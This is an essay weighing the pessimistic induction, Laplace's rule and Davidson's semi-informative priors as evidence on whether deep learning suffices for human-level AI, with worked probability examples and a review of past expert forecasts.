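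Finally, many models still guess when they do not know. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it does not know, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). A month earlier, it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). All three are large language models, so a difference this wide suggests that the rate depends heavily on how developers train them, and that frequent guessing is a weakness of particular models more than a limit of deep learning.

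## Does a record of failed paradigms show that the present one will fail?

Philosophers of science have debated the pessimistic induction since the 1970s, although they were discussing scientific theories and not ways of building machines.

### The pessimistic induction in science

Scientific realists believe that successful theories are at least roughly true, and that the unseen things they describe, such as electrons, exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Hilary Putnam, a realist at the time, worried in 1978 about a "meta-induction" that would be disastrous for this view. The argument was that if nothing scientists believed in more than fifty years ago turned out to exist, then nothing today's scientists believe in exists either.

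Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, supplied the history. His target was the argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not close to the truth. He called a theory successful if it had worked well, meaning that it explained a wide range of things and led to predictions that experiments confirmed. He then listed a dozen successful theories about things that do not exist, as far as anyone can now tell. Two of them were:

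- The caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. Lavoisier, Laplace and others used it to explain how heat spreads and what it does in chemical reactions.
- The optical ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory implied that the shadow of a round disc has a bright spot at its center. This seemed absurd, but an experiment found the spot. James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics.

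Laudan guessed that there had been six successful theories about things that don't exist for every one about something real. He did not say how he arrived at the figure.

People have drawn two conclusions from such lists. The more ambitious one is that current theories are probably false. The other is that success is not a reliable sign of truth, which could be so even if every current theory were true. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, thinks Laudan wanted to show only the second.

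### The argument applied to AI

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote that "every path to AI has proved surprisingly difficult to date". His remark about optimistic pioneers covered direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, which breeds programs by variation and selection. Neither he nor AI Impacts, which lists the remark as an outside-view argument against current methods, set out the argument in steps, but it could go like this:

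1. Symbolic AI, hand-entered knowledge and early neural networks all had successes that looked like steps toward human-level AI.
2. Because of these successes, well-informed researchers expected the methods to get there.
3. All of these methods fell short.
4. Deep learning resembles them in the ways that matter, since it too has impressive successes and optimistic pioneers.
5. So deep learning will probably fall short as well.

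Chalmers concluded only that optimism should be "leavened with caution". He still thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, though its arrival within thirty years would have surprised him.

Saatsi's distinction is useful here. The history of AI is good evidence for the modest conclusion that early success is a poor sign that a method is enough. The General Problem Solver is probably the clearest case. It is much less clear whether that history also supports the prediction that deep learning will fall short, and most of the philosophers' replies bear on that prediction. They wrote about science, so applying their replies to AI is an extrapolation.

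### Base rates

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argued that Putnam and Laudan had made an error about probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with figures that work out as follows. Of 1,000 theories, 20 are true and all of these succeed. Of the 980 false ones, 5% succeed, which makes 49. There are then 69 successful theories, and only

20 / 69 ≈ 29%

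of them are true. Success is a good test in this example, since it is wrong about only one false theory in twenty. Most successful theories are false anyway, because true theories are so rare. If half of the 1,000 had been true, the same test would give 500 / 525, or about 95%. A long list of successful but false theories might therefore show only that true theories used to be scarce.

In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender (2004) found that realists make the same error when they infer truth from success. They also need to know how common true theories are, just as a doctor who sees a positive test needs to know how common the disease is. Neither realists nor their opponents know this, and if they had an independent way to find out, they would hardly need either argument. Magnus and Callender are more sympathetic to "retail" arguments, which examine the evidence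 for one particular thing, such as atoms, than to "wholesale" arguments about science in general.

Saatsi criticizes this diagnosis, doubting that the pool of theories is well defined. The pool might include every failed proposal in every journal, or only those by eminent scientists, and the percentages would change accordingly. Worrall's *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism* also defends the original arguments against the diagnosis.

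In AI, the base rate would be the share of methods tried so far that are enough for human-level AI, and the test would be early success. Suppose again that 20 methods in 1,000 are enough, and that all 20 pass the test. If 5% of the other 980 could manage the sort of demonstration that impressed people in 1957, 49 of them would pass too, and a method that passes would have a 20 / 69, or about 29%, chance of being enough. But suppose that only one in a thousand of the inadequate methods could do what language models do now. Then only about one of them would pass, and the chance would rise to 20 / 21, or about 95%.

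These numbers are invented, and Saatsi's complaint about the pool applies to AI methods at least as well as to theories. Still, the example shows that the disagreement depends on how likely an inadequate method is to get as far as deep learning has. The failure of methods that never got nearly that far is weak evidence about this.

### Counting failures and comparing periods

A long list of failures can also mislead if most of them come from the same area. In 2002 the philosopher Marc Lange described what he called the turnover fallacy, which Saatsi explains with a board of directors. The board has ten members, and its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. If nine of them have served throughout and the other seat has changed hands 240 times, a new director would be wrong to conclude from the turnover that most of the ten will soon be gone. Lange concluded that pessimists have to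 show that at most times in the past, most of the theories then accepted were false. A long list of discarded theories isn't enough to show this.

Avoiding the turnover fallacy reduces the number of failures a pessimist can cite, but some remain. The makers of Lisp machines, the sellers of expert-system shells and the Fifth Generation project failed separately, but they all depended on symbolic AI, so they count as one failed paradigm at most. However, AI comes closer than science to meeting Lange's stricter requirement. In 1960, 1975 and 1985 the leading method was some form of symbolic AI, which has not produced human-level AI.

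Saatsi adds that the fallacy concerns predictions that a theory will be replaced, but a theory can be false even if no one replaces it. Likewise, deep learning could dominate AI for another fifty years and still not be enough.

Ludwig Fahrbach objected in 2011 that the pessimists' examples are too old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he estimated that the number of scientists and papers had doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. With a doubling time of 20 years, work more than 80 years old makes up about 6% (1/2<sup>4</sup>) of the total. He placed the usual examples in the first 5% of all scientific work. He thought pessimists would struggle to find even one or two equally successful theories that scientists had adopted in the last 50 to 80 years and then dropped.

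An optimist about AI could make the same case with even more striking numbers. The hardware figures that Genewein and colleagues give imply that the computation available for AI grows by a factor of 3.75 a year. If growth had always been that fast, the last three years would account for

1 − 1/3.75<sup>3</sup> ≈ 98%

of all the computation anyone has ever used for AI. Almost the whole effort, measured this way, would belong to deep learning, and the earlier failures would be a tiny and unrepresentative sample.

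However, Brad Wray's reply to Fahrbach seriously weakens this argument. People in 1950 could also have said that most scientific work was recent and that recent theories had survived, and Wray thinks later changes of theory would have proved them wrong. When science grows at a steady rate, the share of work that is recent is the same at every date. An expert-systems enthusiast in 1985 could have made the same argument.

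The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies to Wray that some periods are closer to the truth than others. Einstein's theory of gravity has far better evidence behind it than Aristotle's crystalline spheres had, so it is less likely to be discarded. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the evidence for Einstein's theory and no longer on the growth of science. Similarly, the amount of computation used in AI matters only if there is evidence that it improves the method. Fahrbach also relied on decades of stability, which AI does not yet have. Deep learning has led the field for about fourteen years, and symbolic AI led it for about thirty.

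### What survives a change of method

Worrall's own reply to the pessimists is that a change of theory destroys less than it seems to. He revived an idea that Henri Poincaré had put forward in 1900. Fresnel had calculated how much light a surface reflects, on the assumption that light was a vibration in the ether. For light that strikes ordinary glass head-on, his formula gives

((1.5 − 1) / (1.5 + 1))<sup>2</sup> = 0.04,

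where 1.5 is the factor by which the glass slows the light. The glass therefore reflects 4% of it. Electromagnetic theory later gave the same formula, with electric and magnetic fields in place of vibrations in a medium. Physicists dropped the ether and kept the equation. Worrall's position, structural realism, is that the mathematical structure of a successful theory describes something real, even if the objects the theory names do not exist.

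Many methods from earlier AI paradigms have also survived. AlphaGo relied partly on search, and Lean relies on explicit rules. Whatever follows deep learning may well contain backpropagation or transformers. Today's research is therefore unlikely to be wasted, but this doesn't support the claim that current methods are enough for human-level AI. That claim would be false if human-level AI needed a fundamentally new idea as well as deep learning.

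It is also hard to know in advance which parts of a paradigm will last. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that people use present theories to judge both what an old theory got right and what made it successful, so the two will nearly always seem to match. With hindsight, large-scale search looks like a part of symbolic AI worth keeping, but in 1976 Newell and Simon expected the opposite.

### Requirements that nobody has thought of

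Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives is probably the strongest version of the pessimistic argument. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it beat every alternative they could think of, and later somebody thought of another theory that the evidence supported at least as well. Present-day scientists are probably no better at thinking of the alternatives.

This needs some adjustment before it applies to AI. The threat to deep learning is that human-level AI may require something that current methods can't supply and that nobody has noticed yet. An undiscovered method is not a threat in itself, because two rival methods might both work, whereas two rival theories of light cannot both be true. Researchers have overlooked requirements before. The seven topics in the Dartmouth proposal did not include everyday knowledge, which later caused so much trouble for machine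 translation and expert systems. The founders also didn't foresee that seeing and moving would be harder for machines than algebra.

This version of the argument requires only that today's researchers resemble those of 1955 in what they fail to foresee. That is much easier to believe than the earlier requirement that deep learning resemble symbolic AI.

Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, thinks that Kyle Stanford's evidence shows at most that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist. It doesn't show that an alternative exists in any given case, and a whole community may notice what each of its members would miss. This seems a fair point about AI too, where many people now make a career of looking for things language models can't do.

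Existing methods may be able to meet a requirement that nobody foresaw, as they did with most of Chollet's puzzles. The argument from unconceived requirements therefore makes it likely that deep learning has gaps nobody has named, but it does not show that filling them will require a fundamentally new idea.

### Theories have to be true, but methods only have to work

Ether theories made correct predictions and were still false, but a method for building AI can't fail in that way. If deep learning produces a machine that does every intellectual task as well as people do, it is enough, even if its developers are wrong about how intelligence works.

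This means the pessimist about AI has to show separately that each old method could not have done the job. The pessimist about science doesn't need separate evidence about each past theory. As Saatsi reconstructs the argument, it begins by supposing that current theories are true, so past theories that contradict them must be false. A new method's success doesn't rule out the old ones in this way. Fluent translation by neural networks doesn't show that translation by rules was impossible, any more than jet engines show that propellers don't work.

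For some methods, the evidence of failure is quite good. Minsky and Papert's theorems rule out much of what people hoped single-layer perceptrons could do, and Cyc fell short despite having plenty of time and money. But a method can look hopeless for decades and then recover, as neural networks did. Laudan gives similar examples from science. Atomic theory did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists abandoned it, and the theory that continents move was unsuccessful for about thirty years before geologists accepted a modified version.

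AI methods are easier to judge than scientific theories in one respect. Magnus and Callender observe that infected people eventually develop symptoms, which gives doctors an independent check on their test. Scientists never get a comparable check on whether a theory is true. But a method that is enough for human-level AI will eventually produce it, if somebody develops the method far enough. A demonstration could therefore settle the dispute about deep learning, at least among people who agree on what human-level AI is.

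### Failures come before any success

The pessimistic argument also has a more direct weakness. If some method does reach human-level AI one day, every attempt before it will have fallen short. Anyone who asks beforehand whether the latest method is enough will therefore see only past failures, whatever the right answer is. Somebody who asked in 1902 whether the Wright brothers' approach was enough for powered flight was in the same position.

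Lipton (2000) argues in *Tracking Track Records* that in a good induction, people would not have drawn the conclusion if it had been false. Koplik spots, which appear in the mouth, are good evidence of measles because a patient without measles would not have them. The failure of earlier AI methods doesn't meet this standard very well as evidence that deep learning will fail, because the General Problem Solver and Cyc would have fallen short in the same way whether or not deep learning was going to succeed.

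Ruhmkorff argues that failures can even count in favor of the next candidate. If the first five suspects the fictional detective Hercule Poirot questions all have alibis, he becomes more suspicious of the rest rather than inferring that nobody committed the murder. But this reasoning works only if the murderer is among the suspects, and Ruhmkorff uses the example of a leaky urn to show what happens if that is uncertain.

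The urn starts with 100 balls. One is red and stands for the true theory, and the rest are white. There is a 10% chance that the red ball leaked out before anyone drew a ball. If somebody has drawn *i* balls, without putting any back, and all of them were white, the chance that the red ball has leaked out is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (100 − *i*) / 100).

Ruhmkorff calculates this chance for several values of *i*. The same assumptions also give the chance that the next ball is red.

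| White balls drawn so far | Chance that the red ball has leaked out | Chance that the next ball is red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 11% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 90 | 53% | 4.7% |
| 99 | 92% | 8.3% |

After a long run of failures, it can make sense to become more pessimistic about the search as a whole and also somewhat more hopeful about the next attempt. That attempt may still be unlikely to succeed, as it is here.

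For AI, there is some reason to believe that the urn contains a red ball, meaning a method that would succeed. Chalmers points out that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, which suggests that people could do it too. But this doesn't show that the right method is already known. Researchers also keep inventing methods, so the urn has no fixed number of balls. Ruhmkorff makes the same criticism of the model as a description of science. The model shows that failures can raise the odds of the next attempt succeeding, but it doesn't give the probability that deep learning will succeed. A long run of failures is still some evidence that the problem is hard, but AI has had only a handful of paradigms.

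### The opposite argument

History also provides material for an optimistic induction. In Paris in the 1890s, the critic Ferdinand Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt because it had not kept its promise to change the world. The physiologist Charles Richet replied in 1895 with examples of questions that had once looked hopeless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two scientists had tried to isolate hemoglobin, the substance that makes blood red, and wrote in 1823 that their failure made it almost certain that nobody would ever find it. Forty years later, other scientists had isolated and studied it.

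Many people now reason about AI in this way, more or less explicitly. Set out in steps, by extrapolation from Richet, the argument is:

1. Critics have often named tasks that AI would not be able to do.
2. AI systems later did many of these tasks, such as translating ordinary text and playing go.
3. The limits that critics name today are similar.
4. So AI will probably overcome those limits too.

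Its examples, like Laudan's, are not a random sample. People remember the declared limits that AI later passed, especially when it passed them in public. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi criticized Laudan for choosing theories that suited his argument. Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists still accepted 72% of them and had abandoned only 15%. A random sample of declared limits on AI, including the dull ones, might differ just as much from the famous examples.

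The record is also lopsided because predictions about AI can usually be settled in only one direction. A claim that AI will never do something can be refuted at any time, but only a theorem could confirm it. Limits that still stand therefore count as undecided, and nearly all the settled cases are limits that fell. Claims that a method will eventually reach human level have the reverse problem, since success would confirm them at once but a defender can always ask for more time.

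Even a very good record against individual limits would not show that a method is enough, because human-level AI requires every limit to fall. Suppose that 20 independent limits remain and each has a 90% chance of falling. The chance that all of them fall is

0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 12%.

One improvement in training often removes several real limits at once, so they are not independent, and the true chance would be higher than this. But it could easily be well below 90%.

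### Do the two arguments cancel out?

The two inductions are mostly about different claims, so they do not cancel each other out. The pessimistic one is about whether a particular method is enough, while the optimistic one is about whether machines will do a particular task by any method.

Pessimists and optimists even draw on much of the same evidence. In machine translation, for example, a pessimist can cite the failure of rule-based methods, and an optimist can point out that neural networks now translate fluently, which was once beyond AI. Someone who fully accepted both arguments would expect AI to reach human level by some method other than deep learning.

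The arguments do conflict if the optimist considers only the limits that deep learning itself has overcome, such as Lake and Baroni's artificial commands, most of Chollet's puzzles and LeCun's object on a table. This record is short and covers only one paradigm, but it is more relevant than the record of other paradigms because it concerns the method in dispute. Critics have repeatedly mistaken temporary weaknesses of deep learning for lasting ones, though some lasting ones may remain.

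The claim that deep learning will never reach human-level AI also belongs to both records. It is a declared limit, and many declared limits have been overcome. But it denies that a method is enough, and there is so far no clear example of a method that was. We can't decide which record should carry more weight by counting past cases, which is a good reason to follow Magnus and Callender's preference for retail arguments and examine deep learning itself.

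Ruhmkorff also objects that the pessimistic induction about science undermines itself, because it uses induction, one of the main methods of science, to argue that the methods of science are unreliable. The AI version avoids this objection, because the failure of a few ways of building machines is no reason to distrust induction. It is what Ruhmkorff calls a local induction, a kind he thinks has better prospects.

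His example is medicine, where the researcher John Ioannidis looked at highly cited findings that later studies had tested. In 41% of them, the later studies either contradicted the finding or found an effect less than half as large. That is a good reason to be careful about the next exciting result. But Ioannidis had dozens of clearly defined studies from about thirteen years, and he could identify likely causes of error, such as small samples. The AI induction rests on a few loosely defined paradigms from seventy years, which failed for quite different reasons.

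People sometimes draw a broader lesson from the history of AI, that confident predictions about AI methods are unreliable. This lesson at least partly undermines itself, because it applies both to confident predictions that deep learning will fail and to confident predictions that it will overcome all its remaining limits.

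## How much can a handful of cases tell us?

According to the pessimistic induction, deep learning will probably fall short because earlier methods did. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for calculating the probability that such a pattern will continue. He used it to work out how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. The rule can be applied in the same way to a run of failures, such as those of earlier AI methods.

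### Laplace's rule

The rule assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the start, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

To see what follows, imagine a computer that picks a secret number between 0 and 1 at random, and then another random number for each attempt. An attempt succeeds if its number is lower than the secret one. After n failures, the secret number must be the lowest of the n + 1 numbers so far. The next attempt succeeds only if its number is lower still, which would make it the lowest of n + 2. The order of the earlier numbers has no effect on where a new one lands in the ranking, so the chance of this is

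1 / (n + 2).

To apply the rule to AI, someone has to decide how many methods have failed. Here are four possible counts.

| Failures | What the count includes | Chance that the next method is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbolic AI, with expert systems as a part of it | 33% |
| 3 | Early symbolic AI, hand-entered knowledge, early neural networks | 20% |
| 6 | Heuristic search, perceptrons, expert systems, Cyc, the neural networks of the 1980s, statistical learning | 12.5% |
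| 10 | The same six, plus rule-based translation, the Fifth Generation's logic machines, Brooks's robots and artificial evolution | 8.3% |

Every row covers the same history, but the estimated chance of success varies by a factor of four because the rows count paradigms differently. A pessimist can lower the estimate by splitting symbolic AI into several paradigms, each of which counts as a failure, and an optimist can do the reverse. If a paradigm has to guide most of the work in AI for a period, the chance is 33% with one failure, or 25% if statistical learning counts as a second. The longer lists also include methods that hardly anyone expected to reach human level. If large language models are a separate paradigm from the deep learning of the 2010s, as Dhar thinks, then the earlier deep learning counts as another failure.

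This is an example of the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many groups of similar cases, and its probability can depend on which group we choose. Philosophers usually raise the problem against frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a group of cases. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, including the subjectivist one, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. So a pessimist who calls 12.5% a personal estimate still needs a reason to count six failures instead of one.

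More data might not help. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish between predicting one case and predicting many at once. An insurer with a million drivers can test which way of grouping them best predicts claims. Roth and Tolbert argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem in situations like this, but can't solve it for a single case, which is what we have when we ask whether deep learning is enough for human-level AI.

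Laplace's rule also treats the attempts as independent draws with the same chance of success, but AI methods have shared people, computers and assumptions. For example, the General Problem Solver and MYCIN both relied on rules that people wrote, so any flaw in such rules affected both. If no method could have reached human level on the computers available before 2010, every earlier attempt was certain to fail, and those failures are not evidence about deep learning. The calculation would then go back to n = 0 and a chance of 1/2.

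That starting value is also hard to believe. It implies that symbolic AI had an even chance of succeeding in 1956, before anybody had tried it, and that at least one of the first six methods had an 86% chance of succeeding. Anyone who thought in 1956 that human-level AI would be very difficult should reject the rule, however they count the paradigms.

### Davidson's repair

Davidson (2021) tried to set this starting value in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that estimates when AGI might arrive. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His "prior" is the probability of AGI arriving that someone would assign if they knew how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not yet arrived, but nothing about how well the research was going.

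He was asking about AGI by any method, so we can't infer from his probability for a given year whether deep learning is enough. That probability could be low even if deep learning gets there later, or high because a new idea might arrive soon. His model is still useful here because it separates the effect of past failures from the forecaster's starting assumptions.

Davidson began by applying Laplace's rule to years instead of paradigms. From 1956 to 2020 there were 64 years without AGI, so the chance for the next year was 1/66. The chance of another 16 failures was

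65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

which leaves 20% for AGI by the end of 2036. But the same rule gives a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research. If each month counts as an attempt, that rises to 99%, although nothing about the research has changed.

His solution was to choose the chance of success on the first attempt, p, from evidence about other difficult projects. After n failures, the chance for the next attempt is

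1 / (1/p + n).

With p = 1/2 this is Laplace's rule. A forecaster who uses a smaller p has two reasons to doubt that AGI will arrive next year: ambitious projects seldom succeed quickly, and attempts to build AGI have failed so far.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose p for a single year of research.

| Reference class | What it suggests for p |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
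| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or the same method would predict too many breakthroughs |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He considered the first class the most relevant. His 11 examples of it took a median of 75 years to complete, but all were successes, so he had to allow for projects that failed. The conjectures had the best data but resembled AGI the least. He called all the arguments "fairly weak" and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. This does not solve the reference class problem, but it makes his choices explicit, so a critic can propose a fifth class or different weights.

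With p = 1/300, the chance for 2021 was 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures was

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958,

so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was about 4.2%.

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also defined an attempt as a 1% increase in the total work that AI researchers had ever done. He chose p so that a field growing at a typical 4.3% a year would give the same answers as before. AI was growing at about 11%, which fits roughly 2.5 typical years of research into each calendar year. The 64 years then count as about 159, and the following 16 as about 40, which gives

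1 − (299 + 159) / (299 + 199) ≈ 8%.

In another version, each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system so far counted as an attempt. This computation was growing even faster, so the probability was higher.

| An attempt is | Low | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
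| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column reflects the idea that earlier failures count for little, because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable only around 2000. Davidson's overall estimate for 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He gave equal starting weight to the three definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built.

When p is small, the failures barely change it. In the calculation by years, 64 years without AGI reduce the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concluded that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected from the beginning that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, because the failures alone can't justify so low an estimate.

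Davidson's formula also works for paradigms. Suppose someone in 1956 gave any new method a one-in-ten chance of being enough. After one failure the chance is 1/11, or 9%, and after ten it is 1/20, or 5%. Under Laplace's rule, it falls from 33% to 8.3% over the same range. The argument about how to count paradigms therefore matters much less to someone who was skeptical at the start. But the estimate now depends mostly on the one-in-ten figure, which is even harder to support than his 1/300 because we have no list of comparable paradigms to take it from.

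### What the years since 2020 have added

If the disputed claims about GPT-6 Astra don't count, six more years have passed without AGI. In the version with p = 1/300 and calendar years, the chance for the ten years from 2027 to 2036 is

1 − 369/379 ≈ 2.6%,

down from 4.2%. Davidson had calculated in advance what another failure up to 2025 would do to his overall estimate, and it fell from 8% to 4.6%. In the calendar-year version, almost all of the drop comes from having fewer years left. Someone who relied only on this version would be less hopeful about 2036 now than in 2020, even though AI went from GPT-3 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the meantime.

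Davidson's conservative assumption about computation was also far too low. He assumed the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. Combined with the hundredfold fall in prices that Davidson expected, his assumption implied that computation would grow about 2,200-fold in 16 years. At the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, that much growth would take a little under six years. In Davidson's model, the faster growth affects the forecast in opposite ways, because many more attempts have already failed and many more will take place before 2036.

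Davidson listed most of the model's weaknesses himself. It leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI, which some people consider the most important evidence. Its estimates would also barely change if the definition of AGI changed slightly. And it makes the first year of research the most likely year for success, which nobody believes. To test how much this last problem matters, he tried a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements. He adjusted p to keep the chance of success over the first century the same. The 4.2% estimate rose to 5.4% for two achievements and 6.9% for a hundred, a modest change given how differently this version describes the problem.

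Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model with diagrams. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong accepted a series of trials as a rough model but called the starting value "useless", because AI research had no clear first trial to assign a sensible probability to. This is a good reason not to treat 1/300 as a fact about 1956. But a forecaster doesn't need to identify a first trial, because p = 1/300 amounts to an even chance of success within the first 299 years. It is reasonable to ask someone how long they would have expected the project to take, even if their answer is little more than a guess.

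A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post that introduced Davidson's work, argued that the model is too pessimistic. More and more people are asking when AGI will arrive, so most of those who ever ask will do so shortly before it does. If their number keeps doubling, about half of them will ask during the last doubling, so someone who asks today should expect AGI fairly soon. But people could have reasoned the same way during the expert-systems boom, when interest was also growing fast, and they would have been wrong.

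### Is expert confidence evidence?

Many of the people who build today's systems are confident in their methods. How far this should change anyone's mind depends on how often experts are confident about methods that turn out not to be enough. Suppose the chance that current methods are enough is 20%, which is Laplace's figure for three failures. Suppose too that experts are confident 90% of the time when their methods are enough, and 60% of the time when they are not. Then:

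- The methods are enough and the experts are confident: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- The methods are not enough and the experts are confident: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Given that the experts are confident, the chance that the methods are enough is

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) ≈ 27%.

Only the ratio of 90 to 60 affects the result. If experts were equally confident in both situations, the chance would stay at 20%.

The numbers above are all invented, but there is some evidence that confidence about AI is a poor guide. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates often differed by fifty years, and the most common prediction was about two decades away. Of the 62 predictions from people the paper classed as experts, 21 named a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from everyone else.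 Fifteen predictions had already failed, and the most common interval among them was much the same.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this rested on a spreadsheet mistake. The data had no column for whether a person was an expert, and the column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. As a result, Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error and explained that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about what the data meant. By then, Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the faulty comparison in their 2014 paper.

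Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Each group contains few predictions, so the percentages are rough. Still, people who had chosen to work on AGI were the most likely to expect it soon. They may have known more than the others, but people who think AGI is close are also more likely to choose that career. A field devoted to AGI would then contain many people who expect it soon, whether or not its methods are enough.

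The resemblance between failed predictions and the rest is also weaker evidence than it looks. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that Armstrong and Sotala compared failed predictions with all predictions, not old ones with recent ones. A 1960 prediction that AI would arrive in 2060 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed predictions were bound to have fairly short horizons.

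Armstrong and Sotala's reasons for distrusting the dates are stronger than their comparison. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, but nobody gets feedback on when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which is hard work of a known kind, from "insight", which requires an unexpected idea. People can forecast grind fairly well, but it is hard to predict when an insight will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2012. An expert who predicts a date for AGI from faster computers has therefore assumed that grind will be enough, which is the point in dispute.

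### How confident were they?

The calculation above assumed that experts are often confident in methods that are not enough. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found less overconfidence than people usually suppose. In his account, it peaked from 1956 to about 1973, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow expert systems. He knew of only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992.

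Even at the peak, opinions varied. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. AI Impacts notes that their answers were more pessimistic than six well-known early statements, and not much more optimistic than those in modern surveys. A survey of this size is much better evidence about the field than six quotations remembered for being bold.

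Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that tasks such as recognizing patterns and translating might need a different type of computer, whose individual components had no easily described function. John McCarthy, who also signed it, told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". Other pioneers were bolder. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, guessed in 1962 that machines would surpass people in about 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994, give or take ten years.

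Muehlhauser also doubts that Herbert Simon's best-known forecast, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, was about human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. But he expected this because of comparative advantage, with people doing the jobs in which machines had the smallest lead. He still said machines would be technically capable of doing all of them, so the usual reading, that he meant human-level AI, seems right to me.

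The 1972 survey also gives a rough way to replace one of the invented numbers. Take as evidence that a randomly chosen AI researcher expects human-level AI within twenty years. In 1972, when the methods were not enough, the chance of this was about 27%. If it would be 90% when the methods are enough, such a researcher's confidence raises a 20% chance to

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.27) ≈ 45%.

If it were only 40%, the result would be 27% again. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because every settled case is one where the method fell short, so the history only shows how confident people are when they are wrong.

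Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from collections of individual forecasts. About 70% of the 65 forecasts he examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Other researchers might have predicted quite different dates.

Experts have also been too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a machine to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best student had scored 90. The same researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, which did not happen. Errors this large in both directions are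 more a reason to widen the range around any expert's date than to move the date later.

### How quickly direct evidence takes over

A prior of 20% or 8% matters most when there is little other evidence. Suppose critics name in advance a test they think current methods will fail, and that a method would have an 80% chance of passing if it is enough for human-level AI and a 20% chance if it is not. A pass is then four times as likely if current methods are enough, so it multiplies the odds that they are by four.

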